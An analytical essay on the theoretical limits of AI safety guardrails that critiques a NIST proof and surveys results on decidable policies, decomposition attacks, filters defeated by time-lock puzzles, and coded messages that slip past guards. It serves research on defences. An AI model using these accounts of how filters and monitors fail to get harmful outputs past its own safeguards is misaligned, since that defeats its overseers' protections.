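A guard that refuses every prompt never lets a harmful one through. In the table it is wrong about four of the eight prompts, each time by refusing a harmless question. If the company cared only about preventing harm, every cell in the "refuse" column would be acceptable. The guard could then block every prompt without telling harmful from harmless, as a tortoise's shell blocks whatever hits it.

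A finite set of rules can therefore be safe, and a safe guard need not be useless. A company could use an allowlist of ten thousand common questions whose answers its staff had checked. If the staff checked them properly, these rules would be safe against every possible prompt, and users could still get answers to common questions.

The difficulty arises only when the company also wants the guard to pass harmless prompts that nobody has checked in advance. How difficult this is depends on how many wrong refusals the company will accept. Suppose it receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand is harmful. A guard that refuses everything refuses 999,000 harmless prompts. A guard that is right about 99% of each kind refuses 9,990 harmless prompts but lets ten harmful ones through.

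*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a similar trade-off in organisations. A delivery company can give its drivers stricter rules to make sure they serve its goals, but the rules limit what they can do when something unexpected happens. If the rules are strict enough, a driver who finds the road closed will not deliver the parcels.

### Counting rulebooks

A counting argument against finite rules works if we count the possible rulebooks instead of the guard's responses. It uses Ashby's idea that a designer who picks one of $N$ possible machines makes a selection of $\log_2 N$ bits.

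A *labelling* is a list that marks every input as allowed or forbidden. Eight prompts have $2^8 = 256$ possible labellings, so specifying one takes 8 bits. In general, $N$ inputs have $2^N$ labellings, and specifying an arbitrary one takes $N$ bits.

There are at most $2^B$ different rulebooks with a length of $B$ bits, and each produces one labelling, so rulebooks of this length can express at most $2^B$ labellings. For example, a guard that the company can adjust only with three on-off switches can produce at most eight of the 256 labellings. If the right labelling is not among them, the guard will make at least one error however the company sets the switches.

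Suppose that each input is 10 bits long. There are 1,024 possible inputs, so there are $2^{1024}$ labellings. Rulebooks of 1,000 bits can express at most $2^{1000}$ of them, which is one in $2^{24}$, or about one in 17 million. If someone chose the labelling by tossing a coin for each input, almost certainly no 1,000-bit rulebook would match it exactly.

The best rulebook might still come close. Each labelling is within two errors of 524,801 labellings, including itself, so at most about 3% of all labellings are within two errors of some 1,000-bit rulebook. For three errors, the same calculation gives an upper bound more than ten times the total number of labellings. Counting alone therefore does not rule out a set of rulebooks that comes within three errors of every labelling, and a company might be happy with a guard that gets 1,021 out of 1,024 inputs right.

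For a trained classifier, the gap is much larger. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a classifier has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the classifier's description is $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ bits long. The following table shows how many bits an arbitrary labelling would need.

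| Length of input | Number of inputs, and bits needed to label them | Compared with the classifier's bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | $10^5$ | far fewer |
| 2 tokens | $10^{10}$ | slightly fewer |
| 3 tokens | $10^{15}$ | about 60,000 times as many |
| 4 tokens | $10^{20}$ | about 6 billion times as many |

Once inputs are three tokens long, the classifier lacks the capacity to represent every possible labelling of them. A classifier a thousand times larger would still be too small, and each further token multiplies the required capacity by 100,000. The program that runs the classifier also takes some bits to describe, but it is the same whatever the parameters are, so it adds no labellings.

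With a gap this large, even an approximate match is out of reach. If a rulebook has $B$ bits and there are $N$ inputs, then for nearly all labellings the lowest possible error rate $\delta$ is about the value for which

$$H(\delta) = 1 - \frac{B}{N},$$

where $H(\delta)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\delta$. Here $B/N$ is 0.000016, which makes $\delta$ about 49.8%. For almost any labelling of the three-token inputs, no choice of parameters would let the classifier get more than about 50.2% of them right. Tossing a coin would get 50%.

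If inputs can be of any length, some labellings have no finite rulebook. All the finite rulebooks that give a verdict on every input can be put in an endless list, and so can all the inputs. One can then define a labelling that differs from the first rulebook on the first input, from the second rulebook on the second input, and so on. This labelling differs from every rulebook on the list, so no finite rulebook can produce it.

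### Harmfulness is not arbitrary

These results hold for labellings chosen at random, but no company has a random policy. When a labelling has a pattern, which Ashby calls a constraint, the policy can be much shorter than the list of its verdicts. For example, the one-line rule "Forbid every input with an even number of 1s" classifies all 1,024 ten-bit inputs and every longer one.

Harmful prompts also have patterns. A request for malware is still harmful if the user adds a greeting, corrects a spelling mistake or asks in French, so one verdict covers many wordings. Classifiers do far better than chance on prompts outside their training data, so they must have learned some of these patterns. If harmfulness were arbitrary, the training labels would give no information about new prompts.

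It is hard to say how short a full description of harmfulness could be. Suppose "harmful" means whatever a certain panel of experts would decide after reading the prompt. The experts can judge prompts they have never seen, and they have finite brains, so a complete description of the panel would be a finite rulebook. But it might be far longer than any classifier that exists today.

A short description may also be hard to apply. "Refuse any recipe for a poisonous compound" is only seven words long, but a guard must know which compounds are poisonous to follow it. Cohen's definition of a computer virus fits in a sentence, yet no program can apply it without error, and some policies about text have the same problem.

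A counting proof that a classifier with $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ bits must fail would have to show that harmfulness cannot be described in fewer bits than that. The enormous number of possible prompts is not enough to show this. Mathematicians have also known since the 1960s that there is no general method for finding the length of the shortest description of something.

### Rare errors and people who look for them

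A classifier that has learned most of the pattern will still make some errors, and how much they matter depends on who chooses the prompts. The *average error* is the share of ordinary prompts the classifier gets wrong. The *adversarial error* is the chance that someone trying to make the classifier fail will find a prompt that does so.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* illustrates the difference with a security guard who passes a certain door every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to break in unseen. An intruder arriving at a random moment would have at least a one in six chance of meeting the guard, but one who had watched the rounds would wait until the guard had just left.

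Persistence is often enough, even without such knowledge. Small error rates add up over many attempts, as they did over the water bath's year. If each attempt has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A person who learns something from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts.

A low average error may also depend on habits that an adversary can change. Suppose 99.9% of the harmful prompts in a company's records contain at least one of 500 phrases. A guard that blocks these phrases would miss only one harmful prompt in a thousand, as long as people kept writing the same way. It would miss every harmful prompt from someone who knew the list and avoided it. The list is a short description of how people usually ask for harmful things, not of harmfulness itself.

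The same applies to a trained classifier, although its equivalent of the list is much harder to read. Its developers can measure how well it does on prompts like those they have collected, but they learn little from this about how it does on prompts that someone deliberately makes different.

An error may exist without anyone being able to find it. Help Net Security points out that Vassilev's proof does not give attackers a way to discover new exploits. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev says that unknown weaknesses in traditional software have been hard to find, often requiring the resources of a national government. He worries that AI systems take ordinary language as input.

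The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of how safe a guard is. If a guard misjudged one in a million texts of a hundred characters, it would be wrong about some $10^{137}$ texts. These errors might not matter if the texts were all meaningless strings of letters. A guard with a single error would be much more dangerous if users could come across it just by rewording a common request.

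## The NIST proof about finite guardrails

Apostol Vassilev of NIST tries to prove through logic that a finite guardrail must fail. Counting prompts does not prove this. He posted *Robust AI Security and Alignment* as a preprint in December 2025, revised it in April 2026 and published it in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. On 9 June, NIST announced it as a mathematical proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

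In the preprint's abstract, Vassilev describes his result as an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. The abstract of the published *Robust AI Security and Alignment* still claims "information-theoretic limitations" but no longer mentions Gödel. NIST's announcement again emphasised the connection to Gödel.

The April revision contains four theorems, two about guardrails and two about what AI systems can prove in general. Each pair has one theorem for prompts of any length and one for prompts that fit into a *context window*, the most text a language model can take in at once.

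### Gödel's theorem in Chaitin's form

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved, provided that a program could list the axioms. NIST's announcement describes this as a limit on systems with a finite number of rules, but omits the condition that the rules cover basic arithmetic, including multiplication. As Amer and colleagues note, an algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic that involves addition but not multiplication. A finite procedure can therefore answer all of the infinitely many questions in a subject that is simple enough.

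Vassilev uses a version of the theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, about how far one can compress a string of symbols. A million zeros have a short description, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

One can show that a string has a short description by writing a short program that outputs it. Showing that it has none is much harder, because there might be a short program that nobody has thought of. The first million digits of π, for example, look as random as coin tosses, but a short program can calculate them.

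A *checker* is a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only correct proofs. Chaitin proved that for every checker there is a limit such that the checker will never accept a proof that any particular string can only be produced by a program longer than that limit.

1. Write a program that searches through all strings and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof that some string $x$ needs a program longer than $n$ bits. The search program then prints $x$ and stops.
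2. Suppose the search program takes 10,000 bits, including the checker but not the number $n$. If $n$ is 20,000, writing it down takes another 15 bits, for a total of 10,015.
3. If the search ever stopped, a program of 10,015 bits would have printed a string that needs more than 20,000 bits.
4. This is impossible, so the search never stops, and the checker accepts no such proof for any string.

Yet almost every string of 30,000 bits needs a program longer than 20,000 bits. There are fewer than $2^{20,001}$ programs of 20,000 bits or less, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in $2^{9,999}$ of these strings has a program that short. A string made by tossing a coin 30,000 times will almost certainly need a program longer than 20,000 bits, but this checker can never confirm that it does.

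A longer checker can confirm more, but the limit never gets far beyond the checker's own length. For example, the designer could add the fact about one such string as an axiom, but the axiom would have to contain the string, which would make the checker about 30,000 bits longer.

### The steps of Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev assumes that an organisation has a policy about prompts. He writes Γ (gamma) for the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". His proof for prompts of unlimited length has five steps.

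1. Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest member, and one could make a longer unacceptable prompt by adding some harmless words about the weather.
2. Choose a number $n$ and consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length > $n$", where $x$ is a prompt in Γ. Only finitely many algorithms have a length of $n$ or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.
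3. A short program searches through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs. If the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some $x$, the program outputs that $x$.
4. The program mentions $n$ only once, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so for large $n$ the program is much shorter than $n$. If it ever produced an $x$, it would be a short algorithm that outputs $x$, and the statement would be false.
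5. The search therefore never succeeds, although the statement is true for some prompts. No checker can verify every truth of this kind.

The third step assumes that a program can list Γ. If Γ is the set of prompts an actual guardrail blocks, a program can list it by running the guardrail on every string in turn. If Γ is the set of prompts that are really unacceptable, the program would have to find all of them and nothing else, which would make it close to the perfect detector that Vassilev wants to rule out.

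The theorem doesn't need this assumption, because the search could go through all strings, as Chaitin's does. No string would get an accepted proof, and Γ would still contain prompts for which the statement is true. But then the proof is Chaitin's, and it doesn't matter whether the prompts in Γ are harmful, since any other infinite set of texts, such as all possible soup recipes, would work equally well.

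### From compression to jailbreaks

Directly after the theorem, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system. This does not follow. According to the theorem, a checker cannot prove that certain prompts are hard to compress, but a guard can usually decide whether to block a prompt without determining how compressible it is.

Suppose a company bans every text that contains the word "explosive". Amer and colleagues point out that a simple machine can find banned phrases by reading through a text once, so a guard can enforce this policy without error on texts of any length. Vassilev's proof applies to this policy too. Infinitely many texts contain the word, including one that consists of the word followed by the results of 30,000 coin tosses. The checker in the example above cannot confirm that this text has no short description, but the guard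 still blocks it because it contains the word, as would a guard that refuses everything.

Users can ask about explosives without using the word, and a company would probably want to block those requests too. This is a good reason to doubt word filters, because the rule does not match what the company wants. But Chaitin's theorem does not help show that every possible rule has this fault.

The proof also uses one set, Γ, for both the prompts the company wants to stop and the prompts the guardrail stops. It needs a set for each, because a jailbreak is a prompt that the company wants to stop but the guardrail lets through. The policy blocks every prompt in Γ by definition, so no prompt in Γ can be a jailbreak.

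The word "truth" may obscure a gap in Vassilev's argument. Before stating the theorem, he gives an example of a truth that a checker might verify, namely that the policy deems a certain prompt unacceptable. A proof that there are truths of this kind that no checker can verify would bring him much closer to his conclusion. But the theorem guarantees only that some unprovable truth exists, and the one in the proof is about the lengths of algorithms.

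### Premises that would close the gap

Chaitin's theorem would matter for a policy about compression. Suppose a company banned every prompt that has no description shorter than itself. Such prompts exist at every length, but any given checker can identify only finitely many of them. A guard that blocked only prompts it could prove were banned would then let infinitely many banned prompts through, as Vassilev says. But no company has a reason to adopt this policy. Long requests in ordinary English compress well, so the ban would mostly apply to gibberish.

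As the example shows, one way to make the argument valid is to assume that some forbidden prompts cannot be proved forbidden and that the guard lets through every prompt it cannot prove forbidden.

Many policies do not meet the first condition. For example, a ban on a word does not, because one can prove that a text breaks it by pointing to the word. A ban on false statements of arithmetic meets the condition, because Gödel's theorem implies that any given checker will fail to refute some of them. A ban on programs that would eventually do something harmful does not meet it, because one can prove that a program breaks the ban by running it until it does harm. But a guard cannot wait forever for this proof, and Amer and colleagues show that no guard can judge every program correctly under this ban.

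The second condition is the designer's choice and amounts to what Marcus Ranum called "Default Permit", the opposite of an allowlist. Even with a policy of the difficult kind, a cautious guard can stop every forbidden prompt, but it will also refuse some permitted ones. Anyone who argues that every guardrail lets something harmful through therefore has to explain why the company cannot accept these refusals. A company that wants a useful general-purpose chatbot probably cannot accept many of them, but that is a fact about its business, which logic alone cannot prove.

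### Prompts of limited length

Vassilev gives a separate theorem for prompts that fit into a context window, with almost the same proof. It is harder to defend.

Only finitely many prompts fit within a model's context window, so a guard with a complete table of correct verdicts for them would never be wrong. Amer and colleagues conclude that an exact guard always exists when prompt length is limited, though building it may be infeasible. Vassilev's theorem would contradict this if it implied that every guard must let through some harmful prompt that fits within the window.

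The theorem's claim about checkers also has a problem. Chaitin's argument lets $n$ grow until it exceeds the length of the search program, but here the context window limits $n$. If the window holds a million tokens, at four characters per token and eight bits per character, the longest prompts have 32 million bits. A program that contains a prompt and an instruction to print it is only slightly longer than the prompt. So if $n$ is 40 million, "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length > $n$" is false for every prompt that fits in the window.

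Vassilev considers the possibility that the statement is false for every forbidden prompt. He notes that the checker will then never accept a proof of it, and says that this satisfies the theorem. But the theorem is that there is a true statement the checker cannot verify, and a checker is supposed to reject false statements.

The statement can be true only if $n$ is less than about 32 million, and the contradiction requires $n$ to be greater than the length of the search program, which contains the checker. The program in the earlier example is 10,000 bits long, so $n$ = 20,000 meets both conditions. If the set of forbidden prompts contains enough long random texts, the statement is true for some of them, but the checker cannot verify it.

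The argument fails when the checker has a long description. Vassilev uses "checkers" as his general term for guardrails, including trained classifiers. The billion-parameter classifier from the previous section has a description 500 times as long as the longest prompt in this example. A search program that contained it would be longer than any $n$ for which the statement could be true, so there would be no contradiction. Vassilev assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible adversarial prompts, but his proof requires the guardrails to have a short description compared with a single prompt.

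There are even checkers that can prove every truth of this kind. Imagine one that stores the exact number of programs, up to the relevant length, that eventually stop. This number would take up only a little more than 32 million bits. The checker could run all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, which would establish that the rest never will. It could then list everything the finished programs had printed and so determine which prompts have a short description and which do not. Nobody knows the number, and the calculation would take unimaginably long. But Vassilev's theorem covers every checker and sets no time limit, so this checker is still a counterexample for the kind of truth his proof relies on.

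Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every text that fits in a context window. This limits what testing can establish about a guardrail, whether or not it has a flaw.

### How general the result is

Vassilev claims his theorems apply to neural networks, to systems that reason with explicit symbols, to hybrids of the two, and to any future superintelligence, because all rely on computation. The theorems would also cover AI agents that exchange binary messages instead of English.

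Chaitin's theorem does apply whatever the architecture, because it depends only on the length of the checker and on the checker never accepting a false proof. Vassilev's fourth theorem, about what an AI system with no limit on its prompts can prove, is therefore better supported than his theorems about guardrails, since it claims little more than Chaitin did. He also interprets it carefully, writing that AI systems may well prove things no human has proved, but that some truths will stay out of reach, as they do for people.

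The theorem is too general to be much use in choosing guardrails. It holds equally for a word filter, a guard that refuses everything, and the best classifier anyone could build, so it cannot help a company find out which of these will let harmful prompts through.

### No recipe for attackers

Vassilev points out that his proof does not show how to construct an adversarial prompt. Defenders can therefore still make attacks harder, and he recommends that they keep looking for new adversarial prompts and updating their guardrails.

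Fred Cohen's proof about viruses shows how to use a detector's code to construct a specific program that the detector misjudges. Vassilev's proof gives no comparable way to construct a text that a guard misjudges. Someone could easily produce the kind of text his proof describes by adding thousands of random letters to a forbidden request, but there is no reason to think a guard would let it through.

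His practical case, which does not depend on Gödel, rests mainly on the ambiguity of prompts. For example, a request to be shown "how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. The long record of successful jailbreaks also supports his case.

In NIST's announcement, Vassilev says that mathematicians cannot escape Gödel, and that AI developers "likely" cannot patch a system once and expect it to be fine forever. This hedge fits the evidence better than the announcement's claim that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules.

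### Reception

Most coverage of the proof, including Help Net Security's article, repeated the conclusion without examining the steps. A learning page from the Royal Australian Air Force also treats the conclusion as proven. The digital policy site CADE is more careful. Its summary, *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails*, says only that Vassilev "argues" for the conclusion.

The most enthusiastic response came from Cox (2026), a consultant who sells training in AI security. In *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work*, Cox declared that "the argument is over" and that every guardrail has a prompt that can break it. Cox also explains that a mathematical proof must hold in all cases. By that standard, a single unbreakable guardrail refutes the claim, and a guardrail that refuses every prompt is unbreakable, although it is useless.

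The proof seems to have drawn no published criticism so far. In November 2026, Amer and colleagues addressed the same question and compared their answer with about a dozen earlier results, but not with Vassilev's. Their theorem still conflicts with NIST's announcement, because it implies that a perfect guard exists for a finite list of banned phrases.

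## When an exact filter exists, and when it does not

In 2023, more than two years before Vassilev posted his proof, researchers in Toronto and Oxford circulated a paper that applied the theory of computation to chatbot filters. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), as the conference version is titled, compares rules about a text's form with rules about its meaning. A ban on ethnic slurs is about form, because a program can enforce it by searching for words on a list. A ban on instructions for harmful activities is about meaning, and companies mostly enforce such bans with filters that are themselves language models.

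### Judging text by its meaning

A chatbot can write programs, and its owner may want to block any that would act as malware. Rice's theorem, which also limits antivirus scanners, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program is malware. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that filtering text by its meaning is undecidable.

This conclusion is broader than the proof, which covers only texts that describe programs. A ban on insults is also about meaning, but the proof does not show that it is undecidable. The paper itself notes that real computers have finite memory, so the result "does not technically apply" to them, and that attackers may be unable to find the cases a filter gets wrong.

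### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Glukhov and colleagues also pointed out that people can sometimes assemble something forbidden from answers that are each permitted. They mention a loophole Isaac Asimov described in his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots from harming people. Several robots together poison someone by each doing something that seems innocent.

A guard that reads one answer at a time can miss harm that comes from combining answers, just as a pharmacy can sell a customer aspirin without knowing that another pharmacy has just sold them warfarin. The pharmacies would need to share records, because better rules at either one would not help. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that three guard models judged about 97% of the separate parts of harmful tasks to be harmless, which was arguably correct for each part.

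According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a monitor can stop such an attack if it can tell which requests belong together. The paper proves that if the monitor cannot tell, and the requests look just like other people's, stronger protection necessarily blocks more harmless requests.

The parts are useful only to someone who knows how to put them together. For example, a chatbot that will print any letter of the alphabet in a sense permits every possible text, but this helps only people who know what they want to spell.

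### Generators, policies and guards

Amer and colleagues leave such combinations aside and ask when a guard can be right about every single output. They use three definitions.

- A *generator* is a program that takes a prompt and a *seed*, which settles its random choices, and always finishes with an output. It represents the language model. A generator is *full* if every finite text is a possible output for some prompt and seed.
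- A *policy* is the set of forbidden outputs. All other outputs are permitted.
- A *guard* is a program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. It may be a language model too.

A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. Either of the first two properties is easy to achieve alone, since a guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything.

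These definitions separate what the company forbids from what the guard blocks, which Vassilev's proof does not do. The assumption that the generator is full is an idealisation. A chatbot with no limit on length would satisfy the assumption if it could repeat any text a user typed.

### The theorem and its proof

Amer and colleagues prove that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

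If the policy is decidable, a guard that runs the deciding algorithm and blocks the forbidden texts is exact.

For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact guard. The following procedure then determines whether any given text $w$ is forbidden.

1. Run the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it outputs $w$. The search always ends, because the generator is full.
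2. Give the guard $w$ together with the prompt that produced it.
3. The guard is exact, so it blocks $w$ if $w$ is forbidden and passes it otherwise.

The procedure always ends with the right answer, so the policy is decidable. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but decidability only requires that it finish in finite time. The search is necessary because an exact guard only has to be right about outputs that the generator can produce for the given prompt.

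The proof also shows that every guard for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many outputs. If a guard misjudged only twelve, its makers could give it a list of those twelve with the correct verdicts, and it would then be exact, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number, so the makers of Cohen's virus detector could never finish adding exceptions.

Letting the guard make random choices does not help. For any such guard that always finishes, there is an output that it misjudges at least half the time, so running it a hundred times and taking a majority vote would not make it reliable on that output.

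Much of this follows from older work. Amer and colleagues credit Turing, Gödel and Rice, and note that Hamlen and colleagues proved a similar result for programs in 2006. They also show that an exact guard is impossible even if the generator is not full, as long as it can write the particular texts that make the policy undecidable.

### What a sound guard has to block

A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so its only errors are blocking permitted ones. If the policy is undecidable, a sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive guard, which never blocks a permitted output, passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

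For example, suppose a policy forbids programs that would ever do something harmful, and consider only programs that take no input. A guard could run each program in isolation for a million steps and pass it only if it has stopped by then without doing harm. This guard never passes a harmful program, but it blocks infinitely many harmless ones, such as those that just count to a billion or any higher number and stop. Allowing a billion steps instead of a million would let more harmless programs through but still block infinitely many.

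Users might never miss these programs. The theorem counts outputs but does not measure their value. Amer and colleagues warn, however, against assuming that blocking an output does no harm. They suggest that a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar method that someone needs to recognise a weakness, but they do not show that any actual filter does this.

A model that produced only permitted outputs would not need a guard. But if a model wrote only harmless programs, there would be infinitely many harmless programs it could not write.

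If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, even just by banning a single word, no algorithm can always tell from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. For example, a guard could run the same calculation for every text, allow it one step per letter, and pass the text only if the calculation finishes. If the calculation never ends, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If it ends after a thousand steps, the guard passes every text of a thousand letters or more, including those with the banned word. An algorithm that could always identify sound guards would therefore solve the halting problem. An inspector may still be able to prove that a particular guard is sound.

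### Banned words and harmful programs

Suppose a company is considering two policies for the programs its chatbot writes. A word ban would forbid any program whose text contains "erase". A behaviour ban would forbid any program that would ever erase a file when run.

An exact guard exists for the word ban and for any list of banned phrases. One also exists for somewhat more flexible rules, such as a ban on one word except when a certain other word directly follows it.

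No guard can exactly enforce the behaviour ban if the chatbot can write any program, for the same reason that no scanner can exactly enforce the ban on writing to the boot sector. Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can erase a file without ever returning a result, so Amer and colleagues had to adapt the theorem for this case.

Banning the word "erase" is a poor substitute because it blocks programs that contain the word only in a comment and misses programs that erase files without using it. The company could instead forbid programs that erase a file within their first thousand steps, which a guard can check by running each program for that many steps. Or it could limit the chatbot to programs whose maximum running time can be calculated from their text.

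*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule about form, enforced by a program that checked each of a chatbot's replies for a few secret values before the user saw it. None of the secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The check is exact for the rule that no reply may contain one of these values. It would not be exact for the broader rule that no reply may give a secret away, since a text can convey a password without containing it.

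Amer and colleagues also consider policies about truth and about a text's effect on its reader. A ban on false statements of arithmetic is undecidable. A ban on messages that lead the recipient to do harm is also undecidable if the recipient would carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person is like this, and Amer and colleagues say that their result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

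Most rules for chatbots are vaguer than these, and whether they are decidable depends on how someone makes them precise. For example, a ban on whatever a fixed panel of experts would call harmful within an hour is probably decidable in principle, but a ban on any text that would ever contribute to harm may not be.

### Average errors and determined users

A guard can misjudge infinitely many texts and still make very few errors in use. Suppose a company wants a sound guard that blocks fewer than one in a thousand of the permitted outputs its chatbot produces in ordinary use. Some finite list of texts covers more than 99.9% of what the chatbot writes. An allowlist that passes the permitted texts on this list and blocks everything else meets the requirement. Amer and colleagues point out that such an allowlist exists for every policy, even an undecidable one.

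Somebody has to work out which texts on the list are permitted, and if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can do this for every list. The list may also be far too long. If replies have 200 words and the chatbot has two equally likely choices for each word, there are about $10^{60}$ possible replies, and the list would have to include nearly all of them.

The average also says little about users who want the guard to fail. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from an adversary, $\sigma$ the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ the smallest loss that such an output causes. The expected loss per use is then at least

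$$\alpha \sigma \lambda,$$

however low the average error is. If one use in 10,000 is hostile, one hostile use in 100 succeeds, and each success costs at least a million dollars, the expected loss is at least one dollar per use. For a chatbot with a million uses a day, that is a million dollars a day. The calculation is just as valid for decidable policies, because a guard can make errors even where an exact guard is possible.

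Amer and colleagues therefore recommend replacing rules of the form "never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary.

### Exact guards that nobody can build

Every real chatbot has a maximum output length, so an exact guard exists in principle for any policy. It is a table that lists the correct verdict for every possible output.

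For texts of only a hundred characters, the table would need about $10^{70}$ entries for every atom in the visible universe, by Ashby's estimate of the number of atoms. A short program could replace the table if the policy had a simple enough pattern.

Besides the table's size, another obstacle is that even a single verdict can be very hard to find. If a program erases a file when it finds a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, someone would have to settle the conjecture to fill in the program's entry.

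There is also no general method for finding the verdicts. Amer and colleagues prove that, if a policy is undecidable when texts can be of unlimited length, no algorithm can take a maximum length and produce an exact guard for it. Such an algorithm would make the policy decidable, because anyone could check a text by measuring its length, producing the guard for that length, and running it. A designer may still find an exact guard for one particular length, perhaps even one that takes little compute.

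Glukhov and colleagues suggest limiting a model to prompts and replies that its provider has approved in advance. The model would then work like a large lookup table, and the provider could in principle check every combination of prompts and replies. They expect there would usually be too many combinations to check in practice.

They also prove that filtering can be impossible when outputs have a limited length. This is compatible with the existence of an exact guard because, in their proof, a text's harmfulness depends on the reader. A harmless-looking reply might carry a forbidden message to someone who knows the right code, as the sugar in the prisoner's coffee might have done. A guard that has to allow for every code a reader could know must either block everything or pass everything. Amer and colleagues avoid this problem because their policies are fixed sets of texts, which are forbidden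 or permitted regardless of who reads them.

### Filters that are much faster than the model

Even if a company can build an exact guard, the guard may be too slow to use. A large guard adds delay and cost to every request, so companies have good reason to want faster filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect.

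Their main result depends on *time-lock puzzles*. Someone can make a time-lock puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of time, even with many computers working in parallel. The theorem starts from any source of harmless prompts that are sufficiently varied. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is also a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which two things are true:

- the harmful prompts can make the model produce harmful outputs, and
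- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones noticeably better than by guessing.

A filter with as much time as the model could run the same computation and determine what the prompt leads to, so the problem is decidable.

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. The theorem uses a 1996 design by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and colleagues, which assumes there is no shortcut through a certain long series of multiplications. Cryptographers' decades of experience support this assumption, but a quantum computer could break the design. The published version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), describes newer puzzles that might withstand quantum computers and leaves open whether the theorem can use them.

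The harmless prompts must be varied because a filter could otherwise list them and block everything else. The theorem also requires the filter to accept nearly all harmless prompts, since a filter that refused every prompt would block all the harmful ones.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies to some models, not all. Ball and colleagues construct a model specially for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that someone who builds a filter without access to the model's internal workings has to be prepared for any model, and that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have later led to real thefts. This argument is fair for a regulator who has to rely on a filter around a secret model, but weaker for a company that trained its own model and can examine it.

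The required difference in speed is also larger than it sounds. The formal theorem assumes that the model takes roughly $t$ steps for each token, and it covers filters that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is some number between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. It would not cover a filter that did a hundredth of the model's work, which would take ten billion steps. The theorem is therefore weaker than Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filtering requires resources "comparable to those used for the LLM itself".

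The paper has a separate theorem for filters that read the model's outputs, and it holds even for some filters that are slower than the model. The theorem assumes that working out whether an output is harmful takes more time than the filter has. Its example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. The paper acknowledges that a filter is trivial to build for outputs whose harm is easy to recognise.

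### Four limits and their remedies

Even a guard that receives all the relevant information can face four different limits, and a remedy for one may not help with another. More computing time helps a guard that has too little time to do the necessary work, but not one whose description is too short to specify its policy. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a limit based on description length and notes that its argument does not depend on computing power. Extra responses would not make an undecidable policy decidable either.

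| Limit | Main result | What it assumes | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few responses | Ashby's law | With any one response, only a limited number of disturbances lead to the same outcome, and few outcomes are acceptable | More responses that work, a wider acceptable set, or surroundings that absorb more disturbances |
| Too short a description | The counting argument about rulebooks; Chaitin's theorem, as in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* | The policy, or the fact to be proved, contains more information than the guard's description can hold | A longer description, or a policy with a simpler pattern |
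| Undecidability | Cohen's proof about viruses; the theorem of Amer and colleagues | The policy is undecidable, and the model can produce the texts that make it so, at any length | A stricter policy that is decidable, or a limit on length, though the exact guard may then be impossible to build in practice |
| Too little computation | The theorem of Ball and colleagues | Time-lock puzzles exist, the filter is far faster than the model, harmless prompts are varied, and the model is of the kind in the proof | A slower filter, a short list of permitted prompts, or a model without the weakness |

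## Safeguards that are retrained and updated: what tests show

When someone gets past a company's filter, the company can retrain it on the prompts that got through, much as Ashby's homeostat changed its own settings after a failure. How well this works depends on how quickly attackers find new prompts and how many of those prompts each update stops. No theorem can determine either, so the evidence has to come from people trying to break real systems.

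### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the AI company Anthropic developed to protect its Claude models. It starts with a *constitution*, which lists in ordinary English what the system should allow and block. The version for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. The developers turn these lists into a filter in four steps.

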